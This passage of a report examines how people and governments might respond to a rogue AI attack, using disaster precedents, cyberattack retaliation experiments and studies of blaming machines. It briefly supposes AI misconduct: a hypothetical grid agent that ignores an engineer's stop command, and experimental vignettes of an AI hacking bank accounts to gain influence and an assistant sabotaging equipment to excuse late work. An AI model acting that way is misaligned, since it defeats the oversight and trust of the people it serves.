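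People drove away without panicking, mostly to stay with relatives or friends, and came home within days or weeks. More than four-fifths of the evacuees in Flynn's survey gave confusing information as one of their reasons for leaving. The advice was also alarming. A father who hears that the air may be unsafe for his three-year-old is unlikely to send the child away and stay behind, or to assume that the danger stops at the five-mile line. Officials who order a limited shutdown after an AI incident should likewise expect people to do more than the order requires. If the government told hospitals to disconnect one AI product, many would disconnect similar ones too, and so would some banks.

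In response to the accident, the regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. It did not approve the construction of another new reactor until 2012. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for cases like this, in which a hazard that experts consider minor has large social and economic effects. A nearly harmless accident helped to hold back the nuclear industry for a generation, which is some evidence against the view that people dismiss early failures.

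Still, the nuclear industry was already struggling when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Construction costs were rising, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. An anti-nuclear movement already existed, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. This fits the argument that a shock mainly helps those who have prepared for it. Investment in AI is booming, so the industry would put up much more resistance after a comparable accident.

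### Road deaths after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, although driving is far more dangerous over the same distance. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that the switch had caused about 350 extra deaths, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked aircraft. In a 2006 paper covering a full year, he raised the estimate to about 1,500.

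The method assumes that 2001 would otherwise have resembled earlier years. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for weather, economic conditions and long-term trends, and still attributed 327 deaths a month to the attacks in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 altogether. But in 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues found no unusual increase in driving nationwide, and found extra deaths only in the Northeast, where police also cited more drivers for alcohol and drugs. They argued that stress made people near the attacks drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with state-level figures showing that deaths rose most where driving rose most. Some substitution of driving for flying seems likely, but the figure of 1,500 is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

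The effect also depends on what people can switch to. After bombers killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no matching increase in driving or in road deaths. Fear was only part of the response in both countries, and in the United States anger did at least as much as fear to build support for war.

### COVID-19

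The COVID-19 pandemic is the only precedent here that shows how people respond to a danger that lasts for years. They cooperated quickly at first. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to track visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the drop. Most people stayed away because they were afraid of infection, many of them before any order took effect.

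In March 2020 British officials suggested that the public would tire of Covid restrictions that came too early, and more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking to see the evidence. Anna Petherick and colleagues later examined surveys from 14 countries and found some support for both sides. During 2020 people gradually became less careful about keeping their distance, which is demanding and lonely, though the decline was modest. They wore masks more, which takes little effort and soon becomes a habit. The same pattern would probably hold for precautions against a hostile AI, with people tiring of living without online banking sooner than of typing an extra password.

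Political division did more damage in the United States. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues tracked about 15 million smartphones a day between March and May 2020 and found that people in counties that voted for Trump in 2016 reduced their movements and visits 14% less than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap widened over time. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. The study had no record of who was vaccinated, so it can't prove that vaccination explains the gap, but the gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated.

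Party loyalty shaped how people responded to a virus that was killing their neighbours. An AI system's behaviour would be much harder to see than a full hospital ward, and the companies and politicians involved would have reasons to dispute accounts of it. If the parties disagreed about whether the danger was real, many voters would follow their own party.

### Sputnik and life from elsewhere

Some shocks make people act quickly. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. An American admiral dismissed Sputnik as a lump of iron that almost anyone could launch. Within a year, though, Congress had created NASA and passed an act that greatly increased funding for science education. The National Science Foundation's budget rose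 from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

Some of the arms race rested on a mistake. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the gap favoured the United States, but the American build-up continued anyway. Government officials who learned that a rival's AI system had escaped might similarly see proof of the rival's lead before they saw a danger to both countries.

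People may also respond positively to something unfamiliar. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues asked 501 Americans to describe how they, and humanity, would respond to the discovery of microbes from another world. A text-analysis program found many more positive than negative emotional words in their answers. Participants expected humanity to respond less positively than they would themselves, a milder version of officials' mistake in expecting the public to panic. Another 256 people read a real newspaper article, either about possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or about scientists creating synthetic life. Both groups responded positively, but the people who read about synthetic life were less enthusiastic.

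The study offers little guidance on how people would react to a hostile intelligence, because microbes in a meteorite threaten nobody and people risk nothing by writing a paragraph for an online survey. The difference between the two articles may be more relevant to AI, which, like the subject of one of them, is man-made.

### How closely the cases resemble an AI threat

An AI threat could combine an adversary that adapts, damage to the communications people use to understand a crisis, and dependence on the technology that has become dangerous. None of the precedents has all three in full.

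| Case | Adversary that adapts | Damaged communications | Dependence on the threatening technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *War of the Worlds*, 1938 | Only in the story | No, listeners could check | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Partly: contradictory statements and jammed telephones | Partly: nuclear plants supplied about a tenth of American electricity |
| Air travel after September 2001 | Yes, human terrorists | Briefly, mainly in New York | Partly: many travellers could drive |
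| COVID-19 | Partly: the virus evolved but did not plan | No, though false claims spread widely | No |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes, a rival state | No | No |
| Imagined alien microbes, 2018 | No | No | No |

An adversary that adapts could exploit the good behaviour that disaster sociologists describe. People in a burning building are right to trust a stranger who points to an exit. During an AI attack, the system might write messages that seem to come from a helpful stranger, and people who learned this might become slower to help one another.

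The precedents are least informative about dependence on a technology. The United States kept most of its existing reactors running after Three Mile Island but stopped launching new reactor projects, which suggests that when people rely on a technology, they mainly restrict its expansion. A government that had to disconnect AI systems already in use would face a choice more like the one between flying and driving, where avoiding one risk means accepting another. If hospitals switched off software that checks prescriptions because a different AI system had attacked a power company, some patients would die of errors the software would have caught, and nobody would count them among the attack's victims.

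## Experiments on retaliation against human attackers

People might see a hostile AI as somebody to retaliate against, unlike a virus or a damaged reactor. People who believe that somebody has attacked them often want the attacker to suffer. Psychologists have studied this desire for revenge for decades, and political scientists have more recently run experiments on how it works after cyberattacks. The attackers in those experiments were all human, so the results may not apply to an AI.

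### From harm to revenge

People usually retaliate after they suffer harm, decide that some agent is responsible, become angry, and want to punish the agent or deter it from trying again. For example, a man whose heating fails on a January night would be fed up if he heard that a storm had brought down the power lines, but angry if he heard that a saboteur had cut them, even though his house would be just as cold.

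In 2013 the psychologists Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argued that the desire for revenge evolved as a deterrent. Victims who put up with mistreatment are easy targets, but hitting back, even at some loss to themselves, shows the offender and onlookers that further mistreatment will bring retaliation. They think a capacity for forgiveness evolved alongside revenge, and that it restrains people when the offender is valuable to them and unlikely to repeat the offence.

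Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson found in 2002 that people who chose sentences for imaginary criminals responded to how serious the crime was and largely ignored how well the sentence would deter others. People may therefore want to punish an attacker even when punishment can't deter anybody. This doesn't refute the evolutionary account, which explains why the desire to punish exists rather than what people think when they feel it. But it makes that account hard to test.

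Revenge also seems to satisfy people only when the offender understands why he is being punished. In 2009 Mario Gollwitzer and Markus Denzler tested whether the satisfaction comes from seeing the offender suffer or from knowing that he understands the reason. They gave participants a chance to punish a partner who had treated them unfairly. Because goals tend to fade from people's minds once achieved, they measured satisfaction indirectly, by how readily participants recognised words related to aggression. Revenge made participants less ready to recognise these words only when the offender signalled that he understood what the punishment was for. These were minor wrongs in a laboratory, though, and a country that has lost hundreds of people may want more than the offender's understanding.

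### Anger, fear and support for leaders

People often feel both angry and afraid after an attack, but the two emotions have opposite effects on how they judge risk. About two months after the September 11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. They prompted some participants to focus on what made them angry about the attacks and others on what made them afraid. The frightened participants saw more risk and planned more precautions than the angry ones. Fear also increased support for building ties with Muslim countries, while anger increased support for deporting foreigners who lacked valid visas. Lerner's explanation is that angry people tend to feel certain and in control, while frightened people tend to feel neither.

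Attacks can also raise support for whoever is in charge. The political scientist John Mueller described this "rally round the flag" effect in 1970. In the best-known case, President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51% just before the September 2001 attacks to 90% two weeks later. Richard Brody, another political scientist, argued that rallies depend on opposition politicians holding back criticism, as they tend to do in the first days of a crisis.

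A government that seems incompetent or dishonest may get no rally in public support. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spain's government blamed Basque separatists while evidence was starting to point to Islamists, and it lost an election three days after the attack. Shandler, Dor and Canetti report in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* that trust also fell after criminals attacked a Düsseldorf hospital's computers. The authorities congratulated themselves on the lack of lasting damage, but the public had noticed that they couldn't prevent the attack.

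A government would probably gain public support after an AI attack if it could name a foreign culprit. If the system belonged to a domestic company that ministers had declined to regulate, the opposition would have little reason to withhold criticism of that decision.

### What makes people want to strike back

Of the kinds of attack for which researchers have tested public reactions, cyberattacks most resemble an AI attack. Both come through computer networks and can leave the victims unsure who did it.

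*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports the most elaborate of these experiments. The study involved 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, including a pilot study. In October 2018 the researchers randomly divided 1,848 of them into five groups. Four groups watched a simulated television news report about an attack on the railways, styled as a broadcast by NBC News, Sky News or Israel's Channel 2, and the fifth watched no report. In the lethal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and injuring ten. In the non-lethal version, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each version came in two forms, one describing a cyberattack and the other a conventional attack.

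Participants then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes, against both military and civilian targets, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). They rated their anger and anxiety on similar scales. These are the averages for the three countries combined:

| Report | Support for strikes | Anger | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal cyberattack | 3.26 | 2.21 | 3.29 |
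| Non-lethal cyberattack | 3.02 | 1.82 | 2.96 |
| Lethal conventional attack | 3.42 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| Non-lethal conventional attack | 3.23 | 2.17 | 3.11 |
| None | 3.33 | 1.36 | 2.35 |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that cyberattacks produce strong support for retaliation only when they are lethal. After they adjusted for politics, age and other characteristics, support was 0.39 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional attack. It was 0.15 points lower after the lethal cyberattack, a difference that could be due to chance.

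"Strong" overstates these results, since average support stayed below the scale's midpoint of 3.5 even after the derailment. Nationality made a much bigger difference than the type of attack. After the same lethal cyberattack, Israelis averaged 3.98 and Britons 2.55. Among Americans, the type of attack made no statistically significant difference. Each point further right on a seven-point political scale was associated with about as much extra support for strikes as an attack that killed seven people rather than stealing money.

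Participants who saw no news report supported strikes more than those who saw a report of either cyberattack. In a follow-up with 737 people, participants who had seen no report imagined an attack with many deaths. If people assume the worst when they hear the word "attack" without details, support for retaliation in an AI crisis could be highest in the first hours, when officials know least.

The researchers also tested whether anger explained the results, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Watching a cyberattack made people angrier, and angrier people supported strikes more. The increase in anger raised support for strikes by 0.100 points (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.15) for cyberattacks and by 0.109 points for conventional attacks. The effect did not pass through anxiety or perceived threat, even though every group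 reported more anxiety than anger.

A tenth of a point is a small effect on a six-point scale, and something else must have outweighed it, because people who watched cyberattacks were less supportive of strikes than those who watched nothing. The researchers assigned the news reports at random but couldn't do the same with anger, so some other factor may make people both quicker to anger and more supportive of missile strikes. They calculated that this factor would have to be implausibly large to explain away their result. The evidence favours anger over fear as the reason people support retaliation, but it doesn't show that anger alone would push a country into war.

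Deaths also raised support for retaliation in other experiments. In a 2017 study, Sarah Kreps and Debak Das asked 2,000 Americans about an imaginary Russian cyberattack on either banks or nuclear power plants. Support for air strikes was about 32 percentage points higher when the attack caused meltdowns that killed people than when it emptied bank accounts. Making the damage ten times greater added only about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the 32 points may come from dread of nuclear accidents rather than from the deaths, because every version with deaths also had a meltdown.

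Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge attacks that vary randomly in several features. They found that Americans wanted harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage increased, with no clear threshold. According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder theory* (2022), billions of dollars of damage provoked about as harsh a response as several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less.

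This result casts doubt on the idea that people demand retaliation only when an attack kills someone. Shandler and colleagues tested two outcomes, a theft of tens of millions of dollars and a crash that killed seven people, so they could not tell whether a much larger theft would have had the same effect as the crash. An AI system that wiped out billions in savings might provoke demands for retaliation even if it killed no one.

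### How certain people need to be

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to cyberattacks whose source was in doubt. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China was responsible, or 40% sure that the United Kingdom was. Support for retaliation fell as the agencies became less certain. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the authorities needed to be about 60% certain to win public support. Respondents gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals, and at 50% certainty they leaned more towards retaliation against China than against the United Kingdom.

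Kreps and Das found, by contrast, that it made no appreciable difference whether Russia was described as "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible. These results may be compatible, because American intelligence agencies use "probably" for a likelihood of 55% to 80%, so both phrases may have put most respondents past the 60% mark. But support for sanctions, for a similar cyberattack and for air strikes rose by about 6 points each when respondents read that the intelligence assessment had bipartisan support.

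In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) think that much of the public's restraint about cyberattacks comes from covertness, meaning that victims discover an attack late and can't be sure who carried it out. In their survey experiment, both delay and doubt reduced support for retaliation, even for physical attacks. People may therefore be holding back because of the uncertainty rather than because the weapon was a computer. Unlike the other researchers, they found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

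The railway experiment above found averages of 3.26 and 3.02 out of 6, which don't fit Shandler, Dor and Canetti's claim that coverage of cyberattacks on railways set off "overwhelming public demands for military retaliation", even if the authorities weren't certain who was responsible. They are almost certainly describing that experiment, which Shandler and Canetti helped to run. It shows that some people will support strikes against an unidentified attacker, but not how much difference identifying the attacker would make, because neither cyberattack report named one.

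Angry people who don't know whom to blame may blame somebody who resembles the culprit, which psychologists call vicarious retribution. Peter Liberman and Linda Skitka argue that it helps explain why many Americans supported the invasion of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* describes a similar danger with cyberattacks, where people who can't identify the attacker rely on what a few politicians and officials tell them, and blame familiar enemies.

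A suspected government can reduce public pressure to escalate by denying involvement. Experiments in *Denying the Obvious* found that even implausible denials had this effect. A government whose AI system had attacked another country would surely deny ordering the attack, and the denial might be true.

### What kind of retaliation people choose

Even when the public wants a response, it usually wants a limited one. Good Authority, a political science site, reported on a study by Kreps and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider that described cyber, air and nuclear attacks to Americans. When casualties or financial losses were the same, Americans were less willing to respond militarily to the cyberattacks than to the physical ones. Leal and Musgrave found that people generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack. In a separate survey of 800 people, described in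 The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred stronger measures.

Future army officers are somewhat more willing to use force. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a scenario in which an attack in Somalia caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor.

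After a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the researchers' definition of escalation, which was moving from cyber to physical force or from targeting a group to targeting a state. A cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army therefore had no way to escalate. The cadets' choices also contributed. If they had chosen at random, 43% would have escalated after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents and 29% after an armed attack by the same group, but the actual figures were 54% and 9%. About a third of the cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which suggests that soldiers would not always follow the public's preference for replying in kind.

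The cadets were much more reluctant to punish whoever was behind the attackers. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Many said they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a larger war. Cadets with more vengeful attitudes, such as believing that anyone who kills Americans deserves to die, were more likely to escalate.

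Real governments have been more cautious than the cadets or the angrier members of the public. Healey and Jervis (2020) report the argument, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, that no cyberattack had yet warranted an armed response, even though attackers had shut down parts of Ukraine's electricity grid in winter. The nearest exception is probably Israel's May 2019 bombing of a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. Israel's public military response was muted after it foiled a 2020 attack on its water supply, which it reportedly blamed on Iran.

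A prime minister, unlike a survey respondent, has to consider what the other side will do next. But few of those cyberattacks killed anybody, so governments' restraint after them doesn't show how they would respond to a lethal one.

### When the attacker is software

Software can cause the harm that starts the sequence, but it fits the remaining steps badly. The cyberattack experiments always had a person, group or state to blame, even if nobody knew which. After an attack by a rogue AI, investigators might report that no human wanted it. Officials might be 95% sure which system did the damage but only 30% sure that a person had told it to, and the 60% threshold for public support does not cover such a case.

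People may not feel anger towards a machine in the way they feel it towards a person. If they see the attack as a malfunction, they would probably feel more fear than anger, and Lerner's results suggest that frightened people would favour precautions, such as disconnecting similar systems, over strikes. Anger would be stronger if they saw the AI as malicious or suspected that someone was secretly directing it.

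Even an angry public would have trouble punishing software, which has no territory to invade and no leader to threaten. The computers it runs on may belong to a company in a friendly country. Bombing a data centre could contain the system, but it would punish the building's owners more than the program. Revenge on an AI would also be unlikely to satisfy anybody, if Gollwitzer and Denzler are right that the offender has to understand why it was taken. Few victims would believe an apology from a chatbot, even a fluent one.

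Shutting down one AI system might not deter the next one. But punishing the company that built the system could make other companies more careful, and retaliating against a government that released it on purpose could deter other governments. So people who want revenge and officials who want deterrence would both have reasons to look for a human target.

These findings suggest that opinion in the invented January blackout would change as the facts came in. On the first night, many people would assume a deadly attack and be readier to support retaliation than later. If politicians from both parties then blamed a familiar rival country, pressure for a cyberattack on it would grow, and would grow further if people died of cold. The danger of a mistaken strike would be greatest in this period, before engineers had finished investigating. Once they showed that the agent was trying to reduce the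 number of faults, there would no longer be a case for attacking anyone abroad, and anger would shift to the electricity company and the agent's developer.

How much of that anger reaches the people behind the AI depends on what the public thinks an AI is. The cadets held insurgents responsible for their own attacks and mostly spared the state that sponsored them. If people likewise see an AI system as an agent with a will of its own, its developer may escape much of the blame. People who see it as a weapon or a product will hold whoever built or launched it fully responsible, even if that person never meant it to hurt anyone.

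## Experiments on blaming and punishing machines

After an attack by a rogue AI, people could be angry at the system itself, at whoever built or ran it, or at AI in general. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with short written vignettes about a machine that does something wrong, and sometimes with real robots or small sums of money. None of these machines had seriously harmed the participants.

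### The wish to punish an AI

Many studies show that people will blame an AI, but Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, found very little research on whether the public wants to punish one. The most direct evidence they cite comes from Gabriel Lima and colleagues, who ran two studies with a total of 3,559 people. Participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But most would not let an AI own assets or have any independence, and Lima argues that punishment presupposes both. A court can't fine a defendant that owns nothing or take away freedom it never had. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deter the AI from repeating its mistake. At most, they expected it to reform the system, roughly as retraining does.

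Saying on a questionnaire that an AI deserves punishment costs nothing, so some participants may only have been expressing disapproval. But in an older experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, people who discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of a fund were willing to give up some of their own money if the computer also got less. Afterwards they recognised that money means nothing to a computer. People may therefore act on the urge to punish a machine before they have thought about whether it makes sense.

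Legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy suggests that the counterpart of execution for software could be deletion, and that of community service could be work for the public good. Ungless and colleagues doubt that the public would accept deletion as a punishment, since people don't regard turning a machine off as inherently harmful. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel cheated whether a court punishes the AI or a person in its place. Christina Mulligan, another legal scholar, argues that victims can't simply choose to feel satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent culprit.

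Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found signs of such a gap. People in their pilot study judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In the next experiment, people who punished a machine felt less strongly that justice had been done than those who punished a human. Two further experiments replicated only some of this. Eng and Yam also tested two possible reasons for the weaker sense of justice, that people punish to communicate something to the offender and that they punish to make the offender suffer for the wrong. Both would fit the earlier finding that revenge satisfies people only when the offender understands it.

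### Robots that confess and robots that criticise

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid robot admit to participants that it had let four miners die. The miners were on a runaway train, and the robot could have diverted it onto a side track, where it would have killed one miner instead. Half the participants heard the robot say this flatly, while the others saw it lower its head and heard it say that it felt guilty and ashamed. In two online studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. In a third study, 106 people in the Netherlands sat alone in a room with it.

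The online participants didn't want to punish the robot much. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans averaged 3.13 for how much blame it deserved for the deaths and 2.64 for how much punishment. The Dutch averaged 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it. The paper's title refers to a different result, that punishment ratings varied with how capable of feeling the robot seemed, while blame ratings did not reliably do so.

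Even that pattern is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that people punish a robot because it seems unfeeling, but in one of their own analyses of the American data, people gave more punishment to robots that seemed more able to feel. In the laboratory, neither blame nor punishment had any clear link to the mind that people saw in the robot. The researchers think that anonymity may make people freer to punish online. The online pattern may also have been a fluke. As in the research on human attackers, though, laboratory participants whose anger rose during the session wanted more punishment (a correlation of 0.35).

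Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, measured what people did to a robot that had insulted them. They asked 179 students at a university in Asia to take a football quiz and play a passing game under a robot supervisor. The robot told each student, in front of a supposed teammate, that fewer than 3% of participants did so badly. Half the students were supervised by "Paul", which had an animated face and an American man's voice, and the rest by "Robot 17,541", which had a blank screen and a mechanical voice.

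The experimenter then offered each student a knob that diverted power away from the robot. At the top setting, seven, the robot would fall into "stasis, like a coma". The average setting was 3.86. In a second experiment, 164 students only watched the robot criticise the teammate, and they averaged 3.55. Students who thought the robot had been abusive turned the knob further. The human face and voice led students to credit robots with more ability to think and plan, and students who did so tended to see the criticism as more abusive. On average, though, students treated Paul and Robot 17,541 about equally badly.

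The students' average of 3.86 may overstate their spite. Yam and colleagues had no comparison group that received praise, and the instructions mentioned that the robot used a lot of electricity, so some students may have been trying to save power. The researchers point out that workers in two field studies reported much less retaliation against abusive human bosses, averaging 1.80 and 1.57 out of 7. But workers can lose their jobs for retaliating against a boss, a risk the students didn't face.

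Retaliation against a hostile AI could be similarly easy, because switching it off is both a precaution and a punishment. A government that disconnected the agent after the invented blackout would please both frightened and angry people. The experiment can't show whether the angry people would be satisfied with that, because the students had no chance to punish the humans who had written the robot's lines.

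### The AI, its user and its developer

Any real AI attack would involve several possible culprits. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and the user's at 45. To explain their ratings, they most often mentioned what each party had intended or could have foreseen.

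The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, with a new group of about 160 people. When the user ordered the hacking, blame for the AI fell to 47.4 and blame for the user rose to 86.7. When the user set only the goal, blame was 73.7 for the AI and 49.7 for the user. These figures hardly changed (73.2 and 49.4) when the AI also chose the goal, having worked out that money would increase its influence over society, although researchers on AI risk find such power-seeking much more alarming. Blame seems to depend on whether the AI chose the harmful method.

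Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft, which reduced the causal role they gave to the user but not to the AI. In the blackout, the electricity company is the user, and it set only the goal. If people reason as they did about the bank accounts, they will blame the agent most, and they will blame the company less because there is also a developer to blame, but they won't blame the developer less because of the agent.

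In other experiments, people put more of the responsibility on humans. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people stories in which a person, a corporation or an AI made a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed the AI least. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human, presumably because they saw the AI as less autonomous. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could give up some of their pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished those who had followed an AI's advice as much as those who had followed a human's.

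Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the stories. An AI that thinks up a crime looks like a culprit, while one that gives advice or shares a task looks more like equipment. Blame also differs from liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. It draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In the blackout, that could be the engineer whose stop command didn't stop the agent.

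### Judging every AI by one

People may also hold one AI's conduct against all other AIs, which psychologists call moral spillover. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this in two experiments with American participants. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

In the first experiment, 720 participants each read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment so that the damage would excuse its own late work. Its colleagues' work suffered, and many of them were scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated both the assistant and its whole group (chatbot assistants or human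 assistants) from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to behave immorally, how likely they were to behave well, and how much moral concern they deserved.

Reading about one assistant's sabotage lowered people's opinion of the whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants, on all three measures. The effect was not significantly different for the two groups.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal, that sounded neither clearly human nor clearly artificial. Participants now rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the AI's sabotage damaged opinion of all AIs, while the human's sabotage had no significant effect on opinion of all humans. These are the average ratings of how likely each group was to behave immorally:

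| Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| All AIs (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the second experiment, the moral concern that people thought AIs in general deserved also fell after one AI's sabotage, from 4.28 to 3.65. The corresponding fall for humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, could be due to chance.

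The double standard concerns how much participants' opinions changed. Even after the sabotage, they rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 versus 4.15). They had started with a fairly good opinion of AIs and a fairly poor one of humanity.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group of outsiders, whereas they know that humans vary. This is plausible, but treating the two differently needn't be prejudice. Everyone already knows that some humans cheat at work, so they learn almost nothing about humans in general from one more case. Most people know much less about AI, so a single case is stronger evidence. AI products also resemble one another more than employees do, because many run on the same few models. If an agent attacks a power company, it's sensible to worry about other agents built on the same model, but less sensible to worry about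 a hospital's prescription checker with an unrelated design.

The change in results between the two experiments is also hard to explain, because the researchers altered three things at once: they named the assistant, widened the group, and asked every participant about both humans and AIs. They also excluded about 18% of recruits, many of whom had failed to identify whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The remaining participants gave their ratings straight after reading the story, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts even a week.

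Chiara Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people on mistakes in government welfare programmes. They found that one AI's failure damaged confidence in other AIs more than one official's failure damaged confidence in other officials. Because the officials also shared a job, this conflicts with Manoli's first experiment, which found no such difference between AIs and humans. But both teams found that one AI's failure damages people's views of other AIs.

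### Games for money

Economic games are a better test of conduct than vignettes because participants can lose money by being vindictive, although the sums are small.

*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Players got three points each if both cooperated and one point each if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got five points and the other got none. Thirty participants, aged 18 to 29, played 50 rounds against each of three opponents. They believed that one was a human, one was a program following fixed rules, and one was an agent based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. All three were in fact the same language model.

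When asked which AI opponent they condemned more for a betrayal, 83.3% of participants chose the language-model agent over the rule-based program. One participant felt nothing about the rule-based program's betrayal because it was only code, while another was "very angry" at the language model for betraying them in the last round. People apparently get angrier with a machine if they think it could have chosen otherwise.

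That percentage represents 25 of 30 people, a sample so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to over nine-tenths. The question also made them choose one of the two AIs, so even someone who barely condemned either had to pick. Although they condemned one AI more than the other, they cooperated with both at almost the same rate, in 47.7% of rounds with the supposed language model and 47.5% with the supposed rule-follower, compared with 54% with the supposed human.

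Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,905 participants in its main part. Participants played five games either with another person or with ChatGPT, which made decisions on behalf of a person who would receive the winnings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players who reject a low offer therefore lose money themselves to punish the proposer. Participants were almost equally willing to punish unfair offers from ChatGPT and from a person. The lowest offer they would accept averaged 4.17 units from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human, where an even split would be about 5.

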